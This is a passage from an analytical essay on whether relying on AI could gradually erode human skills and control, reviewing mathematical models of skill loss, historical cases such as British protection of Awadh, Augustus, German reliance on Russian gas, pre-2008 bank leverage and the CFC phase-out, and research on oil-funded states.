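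The official would have trouble discovering this from her own results. Her loss rises slightly between times 2 and 5, but it stays below both the 0.327 she started with and the 0.36 she would have had without AI. Only a comparison with the colleague shows what she has given up, and that comparison isn't available if the whole office starts using AI on the same day. Of all the models, this one has the clearest example of a measure that keeps looking good while something behind it gets worse.

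### Two end states and the boundary between them

Huang and Vishnoi proved that the system has exactly two stable end states. The person either is fully skilled and delegates nothing or has no skill left and delegates everything. An unstable balance point lies between these states, where her skill equals the AI's and, in the default case, she delegates a third of her tasks. Almost any small disturbance from this point sends her towards one of the two ends.

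A curve through the balance point separates the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. The curve rises with skill, so a beginner can safely delegate less than an expert can. At a skill of 0.4, Huang and Vishnoi's approximate formula puts the boundary at about 24% delegated. The official started at 30%, above the boundary, so she ended with no skill. If she had started at 20%, she would have become fully skilled, although her first results would have been slightly worse (a loss of 0.338, against 0.327).

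In the default case, she does worse because she lets her reliance grow. If she permanently kept delegation at 30%, her skill would settle at about 0.54, slightly above the AI's, and her loss would be 0.22, compared with 0.25 when she always follows the current results. The model produces two end states only when people adjust their reliance to how well the AI is doing, rather than delegating a fixed share.

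Another theorem is that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some tasks gets better results at first, but after some finite time always gets worse results than they would have without AI. This is true on both sides of the boundary, but people on the good side eventually catch up, so AI only delays their learning.

Better AI moves the boundary down, so more starting positions lead to the loss of all skill. If the AI's skill in the default case were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same formula would put the boundary for a skill of 0.4 near 10%. An official who delegates 20% would then be unsafe, although she would be safe with the weaker AI. Her initial results would also be better with the stronger AI, so she would see even less reason to worry.

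The equations don't make the loss of skill irreversible, though. If the office took the AI away at time 10, the official would regain her original skill of 0.4 in about 2.2 units of time, much faster than she lost it. Her work would be very poor in the meantime, with a loss starting at 0.79, compared with the 0.25 the AI could offer. Cutting back a little wouldn't be enough, because at her reduced skill the boundary is below 2% delegated, so she would have to write almost everything herself. She is dependent on the AI rather than locked in, but nobody in the model ever chooses to accept the bad rulings that recovery would require.

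A more serious limitation is that, in the model, an unaided person can reach perfect performance but the AI never does. This is why the official's results suffer in the long run. If the AI were as good as the best possible human, the loss with AI would also fall to zero, and she would lose her skill without her work getting worse. The change would be even harder to see in the office's figures. But the theorem about long-run losses would no longer apply, and one would need another reason to think that losing the skill matters, such as the need to check or overrule the AI.

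Huang and Vishnoi tested other versions of the model, including ones with several skills, random errors in how people judge the AI, and people who learn from reading the AI's work. In that last version, skill settles at a level above zero. The two end states appeared in every version, but mostly in simulations and approximate analysis rather than proofs. Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit the model to data on real people, and its unit of time could be a week or a decade.

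### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to put real numbers into a similar model. Their equations also link human capability to delegation, and add social pressure that makes people delegate more when others do. The title borrows from ecology, comparing better AI to a richer food supply, which can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability, on a scale where 1 matches a fully capable human. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80. It was 0.594 at an AI capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. The steepest fall came near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. When they changed the other parameters, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

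But the equations alone put the point where independence stops being stable at exactly 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower figure to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary early. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with an average capability of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. In a supplementary calculation without random fluctuations, people who started at 0.95 and delegated only 2% of their tasks stayed fully capable at every level of AI capability below 1. The lower threshold may therefore reflect the simulation's starting point as much as any property of AI.

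The fit to evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the model reproduces the same numbers that were used to set its parameters. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from four studies of lost skills among students, doctors, drivers and pilots, which a later section examines. They used one number from each field to set one parameter. For example, if students score 17% lower after four sessions with AI, the formula gives a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session, and the model then reproduces a 17% drop after four sessions. It could have reproduced any other drop just as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates leave no data for testing the model.

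Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Their model, fitted to 102 scores with three shared parameters, explained 94.6% of the variation. Fitting a separate straight line to each country explained 98.1% but required 30 parameters, so they prefer their model because it is simpler.

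Internet adoption is a poor stand-in for handing mathematics to a machine. People use the internet for games, messages and lessons, and it spread in the same years as many other changes in schools and families. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues say the analysis can't establish a cause. Average scores fell less than their model predicted, and they count this as support too, because they place tools like calculators in the safe region. This is a weak test of the model, since either result would count as support.

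To compare real AI systems with the threshold, they divided AI scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by human experts' scores. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. These ratios measure how well AI answers exam questions, not how much of a doctor's or lawyer's job it can do, which is what would lead people to delegate. The method also caps every ratio at 1, so it can't measure progress beyond expert level. On this scale, the leading systems passed the threshold years ago in every field with an easy exam, so the scale can no longer distinguish a profession that is losing its skills from one that isn't.

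Park and colleagues also overstate how long recovery would take. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their supplement gives about 2,000 time units for capability to climb from 0 to 0.5 after AI is gone, but a sensitivity analysis elsewhere in the paper gives 77.8 for the same setting. Solving their equation directly gives about 92, far below 2,000 because learning speeds up as skill returns. With a forgetting rate in the middle of their range, capability takes about 78 units of full delegation to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, so recovery in their model takes roughly as long as the loss did.

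Their simulations of compulsory practice are more useful, at least for comparing policies. With AI capability at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average human capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lost most of what they had. Keeping the average above one half required a 40% rule.

### From one person to a population

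Returning to work without AI can be harder for a workforce than for one person, because people copy each other. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person works either with AI or without it and tends to imitate people who earn more. Work without AI pays an amount equal to the worker's skill, which is at most 1, while work with AI pays a fixed amount regardless of skill.

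A population of experts takes up AI only if AI work pays more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI, a person who gives it up has almost no skill, earns little, and may switch back before relearning the job. With Lambiotte's standard settings, people who give up AI attract enough imitators to end the population's reliance on it only if AI work pays less than 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, either population stays as it is. This range narrows to 0.48 to 0.82 if people occasionally switch their way of working at random.

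A temporary benefit can therefore have a permanent effect. In one simulation, working with AI pays 0.6 and most people work without it. The pay then rises to 1.2 for a while, as it might when AI prices are low, and returns to 0.6. After 15 units of time at the higher rate, the population always goes back to working without AI. After 17, it never does, even though a skilled person would earn more without AI. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, extending a boom of about four months by two weeks is enough to make the shift to AI permanent.

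The average skill of the population was a poor predictor of what would happen next. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some returned to independent work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill counted about three times as much if it belonged to someone who still worked without AI, because AI users were forgetting theirs. A government that tracked only AI use and average test scores could therefore fail to see whether its workforce can recover.

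Lambiotte also found that the speed of forgetting affects how easily a population tips into reliance on AI, while the speed of relearning determines whether it can come back. If this is right, good retraining programmes would do more to keep a return possible than attempts to slow forgetting.

Lambiotte didn't calibrate the model to data. In it, people don't look ahead and can't agree to switch together, but real organisations can do both. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a firm that plans for the future and treats involving workers in a task as an investment. Involving a less skilled worker lowers output now but raises the worker's skill later, so the firm may choose to accept the lower output. Whether real firms under competitive pressure would do this is an empirical question.

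### From skill to control

All the models of skill assume that people delegate more when AI gets better results and that people lose skills they don't use. The first assumption resembles the claim that gains build support for ceding decisions, but the models can't be evidence for something they assume. They also describe handing over tasks, which is different from ceding decisions. An official may let AI write every draft and still insist on deciding each case herself, and a model with a single number for delegation can't represent that. Together, the assumptions imply that small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes, and that people can't tell from good current results which outcome they are heading toward.

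None of these models derives a society's loss of control from one person's loss of skill. People often lose skills without losing control. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but governments still decide shipping policy. A society may need only a few people who understand a system well enough to check and replace it. The tax office could keep 30 officials who write rulings by hand and explain the system's decisions to parliament, while the average skill of its staff fell almost to zero. A model of average skill would then show a collapse, but parliament could still change how the office treats carers.

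The opposite can also happen. Officials might practise every week and stay excellent at their jobs, but no longer have the legal power to overrule the system. Or the government might not need them, so their skill would give them no implicit influence. Korinek and Suh's model is more relevant here than the models of skill because it shows when human work stops being scarce, though it covers only the effect on wages.

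In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how individual learning contributes to knowledge that a community shares. They assume that good decisions require both this general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and that people who make an effort to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to the general knowledge. If AI gives people accurate personal advice, they may stop making the effort. Above a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge can eventually vanish, even though the advice stays good. An intermediate level of accuracy is therefore best for people overall in this model.

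This result holds only if people's effort responds strongly to the quality of the advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured how strong that response is. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. If AI can, the shared stock of knowledge could keep growing while people contributed less and less to it. People would then have plenty of knowledge, but too few of them might understand it well enough to disagree with the AI.

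To also describe human control, a model would need to include who is allowed to decide, who could do the work if AI were withdrawn, and how many people would have to agree before anything changed. A coalition model from the research organisation RAND, covered in a later section, starts by specifying whose agreement is enough to settle a decision.

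## Historical cases of beneficial arrangements that became hard to leave

Unlike the models, the historical cases involve real rulers and publics who accepted something useful and later struggled to get out of it. For each case, it helps to ask what people gained early, which ability they gave up, which measures they watched, when leaving was last easy, and what they finally lost by leaving. Writers usually present four of the cases below as warnings: British protection of Indian states, the rule of Augustus, German imports of Russian gas, and bank borrowing before 2008. The fifth, the phase-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, ended well.

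### British protection in Hyderabad and Awadh

The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, lost a war to his Maratha neighbours in 1795. Three years later, he accepted protection from the East India Company, the British trading company that was conquering much of India. In return, he had to dismiss the French officers in his army and accept a permanent British force in his territory (Telangana360, *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance*, 2026). A second treaty in 1800 enlarged the force and gave the Company land to pay for it. The Nizam kept his throne, but he could no longer freely organise his army or deal with other states. Historians call such a treaty a subsidiary alliance, after the subsidy the ruler paid for the troops.

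Awadh, a rich kingdom in northern India, had relied on Company troops since the 1770s. By the late 1790s, it was paying about £750,000 a year for 13,000 of them, according to the manuscript essay *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805*. In 1801, Lord Wellesley, the Company's governor-general, made the Nawab of Awadh disband most of his own army and hand over about half his territory to pay for the Company's troops. The Nawab promised to govern the rest of his territory for the prosperity of his subjects, and the Company promised to defend him against foreign and domestic enemies.

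The next decades went well by the measures a court would watch. No foreign army invaded, and Lucknow became famous for its poets, musicians and buildings. Bangladesh Post's *Annexation of Awadh* describes a treasury so large that the Company repeatedly borrowed from it at reduced rates. It also describes rulers who were busy with ceremony but had little influence over the state. The Nawab, whose power was shrinking, took the higher title of king in 1819 with the Company's encouragement.

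Thomas Munro, a Company officer who later governed Madras, described a further effect in a letter of 1817. He wrote that bad rulers in India usually fell to a palace coup, a rebellion or an invasion. British troops protected the ruler from all three, so his subjects had no remedy, and he learned that he had nothing to fear from their hatred. In Munro's account, the subjects lost their implicit influence because the ruler no longer needed their loyalty.

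The Company annexed Awadh in February 1856 and gave bad government as its reason. GKToday's *Annexation of Oudh* calls Awadh the only great Indian state whose ruler lost his throne for "intolerable misgovernment". The king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign his kingdom away, but he told his soldiers to disarm because they had no chance of winning. The following year, much of the Company's Indian army rebelled, including many soldiers from Awadh. COVE, an online teaching collection on the Victorian period, notes that the annexation is commonly cited as a motive for the uprising. The Company did not recapture Lucknow until March 1858.

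The Nawab of Awadh who signed the treaty of 1801 probably never had an easy way to leave the arrangement. The East India Company had put him on the throne three years earlier by deposing his predecessor. In 1799, he offered to abdicate, then withdrew the offer when Wellesley wouldn't let his son succeed him. Awadh could have refused more easily while it still had a strong army, but the Company had already beaten that army in 1764. The case therefore supports the claim that giving up an ability makes decisions harder to reverse. It is poor evidence that gains build support for giving up abilities, because the Nawab gave way to threats, and the best-documented gains went to his court.

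The Company's defenders blamed Awadh's kings for the disorder in the kingdom, while critics from Munro onwards blamed the alliance. There is also a broader dispute about how much power Indian princes kept. An essay in The India Forum (2021) rejects the idea that they were puppets, noting that they controlled two-fifths of the subcontinent's territory and a quarter of its population. Hyderabad fits that view better than Awadh. It lost the province of Berar in 1853 because of debts for another British-officered force, but survived as a state until India absorbed it in 1948. Similar treaties left both rulers unable to resist annexation, and the British decided whether to annex their states.

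### The settlement of Augustus

Romans fought a series of civil wars between 49 and 30 BC. In January 27 BC, the winner, Octavian, announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over the provinces that held most of the legions, and it kept renewing the command until he died in AD 14. From 23 BC, he also had the powers of a tribune, so he could propose laws and veto other officials without standing for election. Romans went on electing consuls, and the Senate went on meeting.

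The gains were large. Rome had no major civil war for almost a century. Roman silver smelting released lead into the air, and some of it settled on Greenland. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) uses this lead to track the Roman economy. Emissions rose and fell with wars and political unrest under the republic and peaked under the empire. Lead measures mining and minting, not how well farmers ate, but very few other economic records cover the period year by year.

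The historian Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus died, gave an early version of the argument that prosperity can hide a loss of control. In his *Annals*, Augustus wins over the soldiers with gifts, the people with grain and everyone with the pleasures of peace, then gradually takes over the work of the Senate, the officials and the laws. The offices keep their old names. Tacitus asks how many people were left by the end of the reign who had seen the republic. The tax office had a similar loss of experience once everyone who could write a ruling had retired.

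But some Romans wanted to give Augustus more power because times were bad. In 22 BC, after floods and a food shortage, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made him dictator. He refused the title but took charge of the grain supply. Memories of civil war probably also increased his support, so fear may explain as much of it as contentment does.

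Leaving Augustus's system was probably easiest in its first few years. In 23 BC, Augustus fell so ill that he gave his signet ring to his general Agrippa and his state papers to the other consul. If he had died, many senators would still have known how to run a republic, although rival generals might have started another war. In AD 6, he created a treasury to pay soldiers when they retired, which made them depend on the new system for their old age.

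The Senate had a chance to restore the Republic in AD 41, after officers of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Senators discussed doing without emperors, but the guard had already chosen Caligula's uncle Claudius, who promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces. According to the biographer Suetonius, the crowd outside also called for a single ruler. The Senate still had formal authority but no army or public support, and it gave in within about two days. When civil war returned in AD 68, the generals fought over who would be emperor. Of all the cases, this episode most strongly supports the claim that people may notice a loss too late to reverse it.

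Historians disagree about how much the republic's old forms hid. Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), saw them as a façade for a faction that had taken power by force, though he also thought a small group of noble families had run the republic before then. Fergus Millar argued in *Triumvirate and Principate* (1973) that people at the time openly described Augustus as a sole ruler. Henrik Mouritsen argued in *Plebs and Politics in the Late Roman Republic* (2001) that even before Augustus, only a small fraction of citizens could have voted, partly because the voting places in Rome couldn't hold more.

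If Mouritsen is right, most Romans had little explicit influence to lose, and the main losers were senators. If Millar is right, Romans could see what was happening and accepted it. That would count against the idea that the benefits hid the loss of control, but it would not be reassuring, since better ways of measuring control don't help people who already know they are losing it and prefer the peace.

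### German reliance on Russian gas

In 1970, West Germany agreed to supply steel pipes in exchange for Soviet gas, which began to arrive in 1973, according to the broadcaster DW. Deliveries continued through the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Prospect's *Germany's great escape* describes how Germans came to see the Russians as predictable partners who honoured their contracts. Russian gas exports to Germany rose from 29.6 billion cubic metres in 2003 to 65.7 billion in 2017, according to New Eastern Europe (2022). By 2020, Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas imports.

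Germany gave up alternatives that could have reduced its dependence on Russian gas. *A dangerous dependence on Russia. Germany and the gas crisis*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW the day before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, lists several. As early as 2005, companies proposed a terminal to receive liquefied natural gas by ship, but the government didn't provide the rules or money to make it viable. In 2015, Wintershall, a gas company controlled by the chemical company BASF, received a stake in a Siberian gas field. In exchange, Russia's Gazprom got two German gas storage sites, including the country's largest, at Rehden.

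Businesses and politicians mostly watched price and reliability, which stayed good for decades but gave no sign of who could leave the storage sites empty. In the second half of 2021, Gazprom held gas back. Germany's storage was 68% full on average at the start of that heating season, which was already exceptionally low. The Rehden site was only 8% full. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, write that the public and media largely missed this at first, probably in part because data on gas flows were hard to get.

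The dependence was public knowledge. *German-Russian Gas Relations* (Mitrova and Westphal, 2017) described a political debate over the import volumes and over Nord Stream 2, a planned second pipeline system under the Baltic Sea. According to OSW, Poland, Ukraine, the Baltic states, the European Commission and the United States opposed the pipeline. German leaders went ahead because they believed Russia needed the revenue too much to use gas as a weapon.

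That belief had scholarly support. Lutz (2024), in *An Avoidable Dependency?*, reviewed six books, including one that the historian Jeronim Perović finished in autumn 2021. Perović argued that Vladimir Putin's system depended on the gas trade more than Europe did, because Europe could find other suppliers while Russia's pipelines ran west. Europe did have other options, but he was wrong to expect that Russia would therefore remain a reliable supplier. Perović also dated the crucial phase of dependence to the 1990s and 2000s rather than the 1970s. If so, Germany could have ended its dependence cheaply until fairly recently. Even in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, Germany could have started building other routes. The EU was then fitting pipelines so that Norwegian gas could reach Poland in an emergency, but Prospect points out that Germany was planning its second Baltic pipeline.

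After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany kept buying Russian gas while Germans argued fiercely over whether they could stop. Moll, Schularick and several other economists estimated that a sudden stop would cost 1–3% of output in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6–12%. BASF's chief executive asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

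Russia then made the decision for Germany when Gazprom cut flows through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them completely on 31 August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years, with industry down 26% and households down 17%. The economy still grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but the expected chain reaction through the rest of industry didn't happen. BASF found that its largest plant could run on half its usual gas, and that the company could import ammonia from its own factory in the United States. OSW had expected Germany to open a gas terminal in 2025 at the earliest, but a floating one opened in December 2022.

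Moll and colleagues explain the mild result with a simple calculation. If companies could not replace any gas with other inputs, a 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20%. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, would then be 0. If it is 0.05, which is still very low, output falls by 2.7%. Because gas is a small share of total costs, even a little substitution prevents most of the loss.

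Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, gives a much bleaker account. He finds that after a year, output was 4.3% below what economic institutes had forecast before the crisis. By the same method, the shortfall was 2.5% in the Covid-19 crisis and 5.8% in the financial crisis. Real wages were 3.4% below forecast, and in 2022 they fell by more than in any year since 1950. He puts the total cost at about €100 billion and thinks Germany avoided a worse outcome partly by luck.

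Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Krebs counts everything the war did to the economy, including its effects on confidence and interest rates, so his 4.3% overstates the cost of losing Russian gas alone. But Moll and colleagues can't infer a low cost from how little the economy shrank, since it might otherwise have grown strongly, and they acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They have the better evidence on luck, because the winter was only slightly milder than expected, and French nuclear plants, European rivers and a large American gas terminal all produced less than usual. Both sides were also judging their own forecasts, and Krebs had written one of the studies that warned of a 12% loss.

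Even on Krebs's figures, giving up Russian gas cost Germany far less than 12%. Moll and colleagues also calculate that Germany could have stopped importing it in March 2022 and still ended the following winter with its gas storage about 25% full. They think the industries that had bet on Russian gas had a reason to exaggerate how badly Germany needed it, and politicians turned to those industries for advice. Leaders can therefore be dependent on an arrangement, in the sense that they won't accept the loss from leaving it, because they have misjudged how large that loss would be. An organisation that has never tried to leave an arrangement may only be able to ask people who profit from staying how much it would lose.

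The costs have also lasted beyond the first winter. Clean Energy Wire's *German industry used less energy in 2025 amid high prices* (2026) reports that energy-intensive companies paid about €49 per megawatt-hour for gas in 2025, more than double the 2019 price. By May 2026, those industries were producing 15% less than at the start of the war, though Chinese competition, US tariffs and high labour costs also hurt them. Germany still depends on imported gas. In August 2026, as a war in Iran disrupted supplies, Munster and Lehner's *Germany's gas gamble puts Europe's winter at risk* (2026) described Europe's reserves as dangerously low.

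### Calm markets and bank borrowing before 2008

In the years before 2008, inflation was low, recessions were mild and credit was cheap. In 2004, a record 69% of American households owned their homes. Banks made large profits, and their own risk figures looked reassuring.

Value at risk was a widely used measure of the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Banks usually estimated it from recent price movements, and from the late 1990s international rules let them use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. After a few years of small price movements, the same assets had a lower value at risk, although a crash would still have caused equally large losses.

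A bank might have $10 billion of its own capital and a rule that value at risk can't exceed $1 billion. If value at risk is 2% of assets, the bank can hold $50 billion of assets. If markets calm down and the figure drops to 1%, it can borrow more and hold $100 billion. Its measured risk is still $1 billion, but a 10% fall in asset prices would now wipe out all of its capital instead of half. When volatility returns to its old level, the bank's value at risk doubles to $2 billion, so it must sell half its assets. Other banks with the same rule sell too, which pushes prices down further.

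*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) found this pattern in large American investment banks. The banks borrowed more when the measured risk of their assets was low and less when it was high, so that their total measured risk stayed roughly constant relative to their capital. By the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of those assets would have made it insolvent.

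Banks gave up the ability to absorb losses, and governments could no longer let a large bank fail. The US government found this out in September 2008, when it let Lehman go bankrupt and the next day rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. By October 2009, US unemployment had reached 10%.

Reducing borrowing would have been much cheaper in about 2005, and some economists said so. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers in 2005 that new financial products and bonuses encouraged hidden risks. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's warning slightly Luddite. Competition also made it hard for any one bank to hold back. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive said that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. The second supermarket chain automated its buying for much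 the same reason.

The economist Hyman Minsky argued for decades before the 2008 financial crisis that long stable periods encourage borrowers and lenders to take risks that end the stability. Other economists think measured risk played a smaller role in the crisis. Gary Gorton's *Slapped by the Invisible Hand* (2010) describes it mainly as a bank run, in which firms that lent to banks overnight suddenly refused to renew their loans. On that account, the main weakness was how banks borrowed, and better risk models would not have fixed it.

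*Learning from History: Volatility and Financial Crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tests Minsky's idea with data from 60 countries over about two centuries. Unusually low volatility tended to precede a build-up of credit and made a later banking crisis more likely. This is better evidence than the 2008 crisis alone because it includes calm periods that no crisis followed.

Of the four warnings, the banking case best fits the claim that the measures people watch keep improving, because good figures led banks to take more risk. It also counts against the claim that the loss of control can't be reversed. After the crisis, regulators raised capital requirements and limited total borrowing regardless of what the risk models showed, so the limit doesn't loosen when markets are calm. But people recovered this control only after a severe recession, and governments still can't be sure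 they could let the largest banks fail.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were neither poisonous nor flammable, so industry adopted them for refrigerators in the 1930s, and later for air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning electronics. Nobody could tell from how well a refrigerator worked that CFCs might cause harm high in the atmosphere. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

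The measurement came from Halley Bay, a British research station in Antarctica, where scientists had recorded ozone since the 1950s. In 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the ozone layer above the station had become about a third thinner in October, the southern spring. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but the software flagged them as probable errors. The British team could recognize the change because they had almost three decades of readings from before anyone expected a problem.

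Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments brought a near-total ban in rich countries by 1996, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The damage takes much longer to reverse, because CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for a century. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

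The link between the measurement and the treaty is less direct than one might infer from the dates. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators left the ozone hole out of their deliberations because scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it. The discovery may still have helped by alarming the public. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), puts more emphasis on economic incentives. The US government estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell the substitutes.

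Industry had warned that replacing CFCs would be slow and expensive, much as BASF did about replacing gas. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the treaty's expert panels with showing otherwise. On these panels, engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out how quickly the chemicals could be replaced in each use, and repeatedly found faster ways to do it.

The CFC phase-out shows that societies can leave a technology they depend on. It is weaker evidence that they can take back decisions they have ceded. Industries depended on CFCs, but this didn't reduce governments' power to regulate them or the skills of the officials who negotiated the treaty. A government that relied on AI to assess AI's harms, draft a treaty and check compliance would depend on the technology it was trying to regulate.

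### How much these cases can support

History includes beneficial arrangements that became hard to leave, but studying only those cases can't show what caused the difficulty or how common it is. The political scientist Barbara Geddes described this selection problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). If 1,000 societies accepted a useful arrangement and ten later couldn't leave, describing four of those ten would make the danger look overwhelming, even though 99% of the societies could still leave. The same four cases would look just as convincing if 500 societies had been trapped. Adding CFCs, a famous case of successful exit, doesn't solve this because that case is also hand-picked.

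A better sample would include arrangements that nobody writes about because they caused no trouble. Most cities, for example, have depended on piped water for generations without their residents losing much control over anything else. Danielsson and colleagues could include uneventful periods because countries keep records of share prices, but no comparable record exists of societies' ability to change course. Later sections cover oil states and pilots who rely on autopilots, which at least allow comparisons across many countries or people.

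Hand-picked cases can still disprove a general rule or show that a mechanism is possible, even if such cases are rare. For example, Germany replaced more than half of its gas supply within months, after 50 years of growing reliance on it. Awadh kept its king, court and treasury while losing the means to defend itself.

It is harder to know whether any of this applies to AI, because in every cautionary case power went to other people. The East India Company, Augustus and Gazprom had their own aims and used others' dependence on them to pursue those aims. An AI system that does what its owners ask has no such aims, so these three cases may be too pessimistic a guide. Banking is closer to the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since nobody planned the crisis and each bank had its own reasons to borrow more.

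But the people who gained power also needed other people. The Company needed Indian soldiers, and their rebellion in 1857 led the British government to end the Company's rule in India the following year. Roman emperors needed their guards, who killed several of them. Russia needed customers, and it lost most of its European gas market after it cut them off. Each new holder of power could lose it if enough people stopped cooperating. Automated forces would weaken that check, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, which would make the historical cases too optimistic a guide to AI.

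## Oil-funded states and governments that do not need taxpayers

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. There are enough of these states for researchers to compare them with other countries over several decades, which hand-picked cases like Awadh and Augustan Rome don't allow. Some also have citizens who live very comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them.

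In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these states to predict how AI will affect politics. They argue that governments look after people because people bring in revenue and can affect whether rulers stay in power. A government that sells oil gets its revenue without them. Drago and Laine expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to be in the same position, but for longer, because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison when they argue that state payments to people without jobs would move the problem rather than solve it.

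Drago and Laine expect most people to end up poor, but they cite a comparison that shows how widely living conditions can vary between oil states. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, 109 of every 1,000 infants still died in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

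Prosperity could hide a loss of control only in a state like Oman, where oil money reaches the public, because people in a state like Equatorial Guinea can see that the money isn't reaching them.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how well its fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. By his estimate, a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale.

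The predicted damage was greatest in poor countries. Finding an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 if its income were $800 per head, but by only 0.16 if its income were $8,000 per head.

Ross also tested three possible reasons for the effect. Oil money might let rulers keep taxes low, so that people demand less. It might also pay for jobs and services that keep people content, or for soldiers. When he added the share of revenue from ordinary taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These tests are crude, use different sets of countries, and leave most of the effect unexplained. The reason still matters here, because the effect would fit the claim that gains build support for ceding decisions only if citizens were content rather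 than frightened.

The main weakness in Ross's evidence appears in a footnote. When he added fixed effects, which in practice compare each country only with itself in other years, oil had no statistically significant effect. This method removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial past, so perhaps the oil states were undemocratic for some other lasting reason. But a country's reliance on oil often changes slowly, so the method also discards much of the evidence.

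Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they tracked that relied on oil or minerals, only eight followed the expected pattern of becoming less democratic as resource wealth grew. Nineteen became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. A fixed-effects analysis of 163 countries also found no harm to democracy from oil.

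Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two criticisms. The first was that Haber and Menaldo's tracking had no control group. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so.

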